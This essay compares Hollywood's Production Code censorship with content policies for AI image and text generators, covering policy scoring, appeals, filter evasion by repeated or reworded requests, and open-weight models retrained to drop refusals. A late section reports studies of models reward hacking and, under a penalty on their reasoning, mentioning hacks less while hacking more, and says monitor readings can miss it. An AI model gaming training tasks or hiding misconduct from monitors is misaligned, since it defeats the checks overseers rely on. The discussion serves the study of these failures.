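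Averaging the scores gives a score for the whole policy. If reviewers using the outcome judgment agree on five of the six requests and split evenly on the corpse, the policy scores about 0.17. This number means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing drafts when the pictures and reviewers stay the same.

The rule list would have a disagreement score of 0, because everyone can see whether a picture contains blood, but it would be wrong about four of the six requests. Low disagreement therefore doesn't show that a policy is good, and a company that tried only to reduce disagreement would end up with the rule list. O'Herlihy and Català found a similar problem in real decisions. In about 6 percent of cases, the model and Reddit's human moderators agreed on a decision that the written rules did not support. The disagreement score is best used to find pictures that need discussion, an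 explanation in the policy or a published example.

Using models in place of human reviewers would be cheaper, but the results so far are mixed. Dong and colleagues compared simulated reviewers with real people on 20 university speech policies. The two rankings of the policies matched only moderately, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. A company could use simulated reviewers to find likely trouble spots and then pay people to review them.

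### Allow recorded overrides

Some pictures will deserve an exception to the policy, as some films do under the American rule on expletives. The image company could let a senior reviewer allow a picture of a bloodstained soldier, or block one of a strangling that triggers no warning sign, as long as the reviewer writes down the reason. If reviewers keep making the same exception, the company should change the policy.

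Overrides tend to favor people who are good at asking for them. A director less famous than Lubitsch or less charming than Sturges might have got fewer concessions from Breen. A chatbot is even more vulnerable to persistence, so it shouldn't grant overrides during a conversation. A person should decide whether to grant them on appeal, preferably without knowing who the user is.

Having people review appeals need not make machine review too expensive. If users appeal 1 percent of a million decisions and each appeal costs $5 to review, the appeals add $50,000 to a total of about $1.02 million. If wrongful blocks were common, the company would spend more on appeals, but it would also have more mistakes to correct.

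### Check against outside complaints

Reviewers who share an assumption can't discover it by comparing their answers. The film industry had to hear from angry fathers how families had reacted to *State Fair*, and Gao and colleagues used Reddit to find out what image filters were wrongly blocking.

People report only what they notice and mind enough to complain about, so the company should also pay outsiders to examine a sample of its decisions. Majumdar and colleagues did something similar for Bluesky, collecting 1,000 unlabeled posts that resembled ones the network had labeled as harmful, and judged about 35 percent of them unsafe. OpenAI tried asking the public before finishing a policy, in pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. It acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

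Listening to complaints can also give the angriest people control of the policy. The British Board turned down *A German Tragedy*, the proposed film about antisemitism, because it feared a disturbance. A thousand letters about the anti-war painting might come from one organized campaign. The company should treat a complaint as a reason to review a decision, but judge the picture by the stated purpose however many people wrote in. It also needs a way to hear from people who never use the product, such as a woman whose photograph somebody else has altered.

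### When the purpose is wrong

This advice would also help a company enforce a bad policy. The Production Code's ban on relationships between black and white people was clear, and examiners could apply it with little disagreement. The ban on homosexuality extended to hints, as in *Rebecca*, so examiners had to judge meaning. Better examples, careful measurement and a fair appeals process would have helped examiners apply both bans more consistently, but the bans would still have been unjust, because nobody should have been keeping these people's lives off the screen.

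A company can make a bad purpose easier to challenge by publishing it. OpenAI argues that if its only rule were to "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the boundaries should lie. But the film companies printed both bans in the Code and still kept them for decades, so publication is not enough. The people a rule keeps from being shown also need some power to get it changed, and the companies that wrote the Code gave them none.

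## Where the comparison with film fails

A company that wants to keep gruesome pictures out of an image generator is worried about upsetting the people who look at them. Film censors had much the same worry, so their experience is a fairly good guide here, but it is a worse guide to material that is dangerous for other reasons.

### Harm that suggestion doesn't remove

Joy could accept a fade-out followed by a couple at breakfast because he objected mainly to what a film openly showed. He was satisfied if a child in the audience noticed nothing improper, even if the adults guessed what had happened.

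Suppose somebody uses an image generator to put the faces of two real colleagues, each married to someone else, on that couple. The picture shows them only eating breakfast in bathrobes, but it could still end both marriages. Making matters worse, the person who made it can say that it only shows two people having breakfast. A sexualized picture can also wrong somebody before anyone else has seen it. A woman who finds a lifelike nude of herself on a coworker's laptop has a grievance even if he never showed it to anybody.

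Dangerous instructions cause harm when somebody uses them. A thriller writer could have a retired burglar explain how to open a particular make of safe. If the explanation is accurate, a reader could use it to open one, even if the scene contains nothing Breen would have called vulgar and ends before anyone touches the lock.

The film record also makes rule lists look worse than they are for this kind of material. The Code's list missed much of what critics disliked because critics objected to what whole films conveyed. In the safe-cracking story, the danger lies in a few elements, such as the order of the steps and where to drill, so a checker is right to look for those. Judging the story as a whole could even mislead the checker, because the instructions work just as well if the burglar dies in prison, full of remorse.

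Film censors had some worries of this kind. The 1927 list called for special care with methods of smuggling and techniques of murder. Breen also considered people outside the film, and Maltby quotes his warning that the script of *His Girl Friday* might give "serious offense" to newspapermen. But insulting a profession is much less harmful than making a fake nude of one reporter.

So suggestion can settle a dispute between a censor and a filmmaker, but it does not resolve the problem when the content involves real people or usable instructions. It still works for invented characters, since a fade-out on two fictional lovers harms nobody. Developers should decide whether toning something down would reduce the harm before they let a model offer a toned-down version.

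### Bargaining with a stranger

Breen settled his objections to *His Girl Friday* in five days, at a meeting with the producer, Sam Briskin, and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to present the condemned man as "a confused soul" instead of a madman and to drop the drunken newspapermen. Breen had also advised the studio to film a "protection shot" for a gallows scene, which it could use where censors cut the gallows.

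Both sides had reasons to keep the bargain. Columbia would need Breen's approval for its next film, and Breen could go back to Hawks if the finished film broke the agreement. A chatbot's user, however, may be anonymous and may never return. If the model offers a milder version of a request, the user can accept it and then ask for the rest in a new conversation. Sturges similarly delivered a script in installments, but Breen's staff knew that the installments belonged to the same film.

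A developer can recover some of Breen's advantage by finding out who its users are. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, lists account enforcement and trusted access among its safeguards. Trusted access generally means giving vetted users help that others can't get. Like Columbia, a security firm with a contract has something to lose if it breaks the terms. But few people would want to prove their identity before asking for help with a novel.

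Hollywood also kept the maker and the censor apart, whereas a generative model is partly both. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, points out that people mostly compose what they post on social media, while a user of a generative model supplies only the prompt. The model composes the result, and the developer that trained it to do so may also have trained it to refuse.

Training lets a developer make forbidden material less likely to be produced, which no film censor could do. But a model can also produce forbidden material when nobody is trying to get around the rules. For example, a user may ask for a portrait of a woman on a beach and receive one of her topless. The history of film censorship is mostly about people who knew what they wanted to get past the censor. A company that prepares only for such people will miss the mistakes its model makes with other users.

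### A hundred attempts

Joy's committee had a small staff and about 500 films a year to review. If each of Grok's roughly 83.5 million monthly users had made only one request a month, Grok would have received about a billion requests a year, or two million for each film. Real use was presumably much heavier.

The same user can also keep trying. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of attempts to get forbidden material, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The filter then has a 0.99 chance of stopping any single attempt and a 0.99^*n* chance of stopping all of *n* attempts. The probability that at least one gets through is

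1 − 0.99^*n*

If a filter misses 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is just under 10 percent for 10 attempts, about 63 percent for 100, and about 95 percent for 300. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1 percent, the filter could miss only about one attempt in 10,000.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make eventual success less or more likely. Someone who sends the same blocked request a hundred times, to a filter that always treats the same words alike, will fail every time. The developer may also close the account after a run of refusals, which prevents later attempts. But people learn from refusals. A user whose request for blood fails may ask for ketchup next, and that attempt may have a much better than 1 percent chance. Once somebody posts a wording that works, thousands of others can succeed on their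 first try.

Even if every attempt had exactly a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts could be anywhere from 1 percent, if they all succeeded or failed together, to 100 percent, if exactly one in every hundred succeeded. The 63 percent figure assumes that attempts are independent, so it illustrates how fast small risks add up but doesn't predict how any real filter will perform.

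Like users of a generative model, filmmakers could try again after a refusal, as Hitchcock supposedly did by resubmitting the same print of *Psycho*. But each attempt took days, and Shurlock knew who was submitting the film. An occasional oversight also mattered less. The double meaning that the PCA missed in *My Favorite Wife* only added a joke to the film.

A company can also tolerate a gory painting that slips through, but not a fake nude, because the person making one needs to succeed only once. For material like that, a comparison based on the average harm from errors per decision leaves out how many tries a determined user would need.

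### Who controls distribution

The PCA's seal had force because the big companies controlled the best theaters. *Show Stoppers*, an economic history of film censorship (Koppes, 2012), reports that their chains owned only about 20 percent of American theaters but took in 50 to 80 percent of the revenue. According to EBSCO's *Antitrust Rulings Force Film Studios to Divest Theaters*, the five largest companies owned 70 percent of the first-run theaters in cities of more than 100,000 people. A producer without a seal was shut out of most of that business.

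The PCA's seal also kept any one studio from gaining at the others' expense. Each studio could make money by releasing a racier film than its rivals, but if they all did so, they risked boycotts and federal censorship. Koppes compares the studios to a cartel, a group of firms that agree not to undercut one another.

*Chapitre VII. Crise du dispositif (1948-1968)*, a French study of the Code's decline, likewise attributes Breen's power to control over access to the market. Once cinemas could choose their own films, the big studios had more reason to bypass the PCA themselves. Columbia had promised to distribute only films with a seal. The promise didn't mention subsidiaries, so in 1956 Columbia bought a small distributor, Kingsley, to handle the French film *And God Created Woman*. Kingsley later won the *Lady Chatterley* case in the Supreme Court.

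No AI developer has comparable control over what people can generate. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers that determine how the model behaves so that anyone with suitable equipment can run it. The developer then can't block a request, check the output or close the user's account. It can limit what the model generates only through training, and other people can retrain the model to undo its refusals.

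Websites that host open models come closest to the old theater chains. In June 2022 a developer uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a far-right message board, to the hosting site Hugging Face. As Gahntz recounts, the site eventually blocked downloads because it couldn't find a way to ensure that people used the model only for research. Blocking downloads doesn't remove the copies people already have, and another site can host the same file.

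The Code is therefore poor evidence that a content policy can keep material from nearly everyone. A strict policy at one AI company protects fewer people than Breen's did. A mistaken refusal also does less damage than it would have in 1935, since a novelist whose scene one model rejects can try another. Both points have limits, because only a few companies run the most capable models and the novelist may not find an equally good one elsewhere.

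### An audience of one

Commercial film began with the kinetoscope, a cabinet with a peephole for one viewer at a time. Koppes describes a man who was showing one on the boardwalk at Asbury Park, New Jersey, in July 1894. A senator and the mayor looked in, saw a dancer's ankles, and told him to get rid of the film or leave town. He replaced it with "Boxing Cats".

The two officials could judge the film because the machine showed everyone the same thing. A model may make a picture once, for one person, and nobody else may ever see it. This weakens the case for relying on complaints. The fathers who protested about *State Fair* had been sitting beside their children, but a father whose daughter talks to a chatbot in her bedroom may not know what it wrote.

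A private audience also removes the reason for Joy's policy on hints. Koppes explains that the companies had borrowed heavily to build theaters and needed the largest possible audience to fill them, so they refused to make films for adults only. A model can write one story for a child and another for an adult, provided it can identify which of them is asking.

A developer often doesn't know whether a user is a child. It may have only a birth date that the user typed in, or a guess based on the conversation. A cinema cashier could at least look at the customer, yet Koppes thinks people widely evaded even Britain's rule that children needed an adult with them at some films. Separate rules for adults and children are still a good idea, but they work only as well as the check on age. Even when the check works, an adult who receives a picture can forward it to a classroom group chat.

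### When a penalty changes what a model mentions

Lord noticed in 1931 that studios had cleaned up single scenes and words while taking up more troubling themes. If models respond to penalties similarly, a developer who punishes open misconduct may get a model that misbehaves without mentioning it. Google reported a case of this in October 2026, though it concerned a model's written reasoning, not anything it depicted.

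Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that simply prints the answers to the known tests. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning too. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

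- Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent.
- The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

The fall of 61 percent overstates the penalty's success, even at changing what the model admitted. If 26 percent more signs of hacking meant 26 percent more hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. The measures may not fit together this neatly, but if they do, the model was still mentioning most of its hacks, but with far fewer of the obvious words for them.

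This resembles the studios' response to the Code, which put pressure on what could be seen, so the studios changed that and left the rest. But the reasoning is more like a conversation in Breen's office than like a film. Breen told Sternberg to call adultery by its name because he couldn't regulate a story without knowing what was in it. If he had fined directors for using the word, they would have used euphemisms such as "brief romantic interlude" instead.

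A film censor who made studios hint at adultery instead of showing it had partly succeeded, because the open display was part of what he objected to. Google gained nothing when its model stopped mentioning shortcuts, because the shortcuts were the problem and the reasoning was only evidence of them. The studios also chose their hints deliberately, but the run doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything, since training can make a penalized phrase rarer without any such intent.

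Other evidence suggests that the effect is real but not inevitable. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had made a similar mistake while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become less useful for catching misconduct, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the mistake would otherwise have added.

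A developer also can't tell from a monitor's score alone whether a penalty has worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) compares training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some ended with the model rarely hacking and others with it hacking almost all the time, but the monitor gave the same low reading for both.

These experiments tested shortcuts on tasks, so they don't show whether a model trained to avoid explicit scenes would turn to innuendo. A developer could test this by training one model with a ban on explicit scenes and another without it, then asking readers what each model's stories conveyed.

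### What a developer can do that Breen couldn't

Unlike film censors, a developer can test a new policy before it affects any user, by running 10,000 past requests under both the old policy and a draft of the new one and reading the cases where the answers differ. Breen had no comparable test, because he could not release a year's films under two different codes and compare the results.

A company that has kept its classifier from three years ago can run it on today's pictures to see whether its standards have changed. Film boards can't run this check, because their raters from 1985 can't judge today's films as they would have then.

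A developer that hosts its own model can also check every output before delivering it. The PCA examined every film that sought a seal, but its small staff got tired, as Breen did with Sturges. Fatigue and personal liking for a director don't affect a classifier, and when the developer corrects a mistake, the correction can apply to every later request.

A classifier that overlooks something will probably overlook it for everyone who tries the same trick. Shurlock's five reviewers, if the story is true, at least disagreed with one another, so he knew the scene was doubtful. Tests before release cover only the requests that somebody has collected or thought of, and an open-weight model's developer can't check users' outputs at all. A classifier also can't detect facts that are missing from the output. For example, it can't tell from the couple at breakfast that they are real people who never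 spent the night together.
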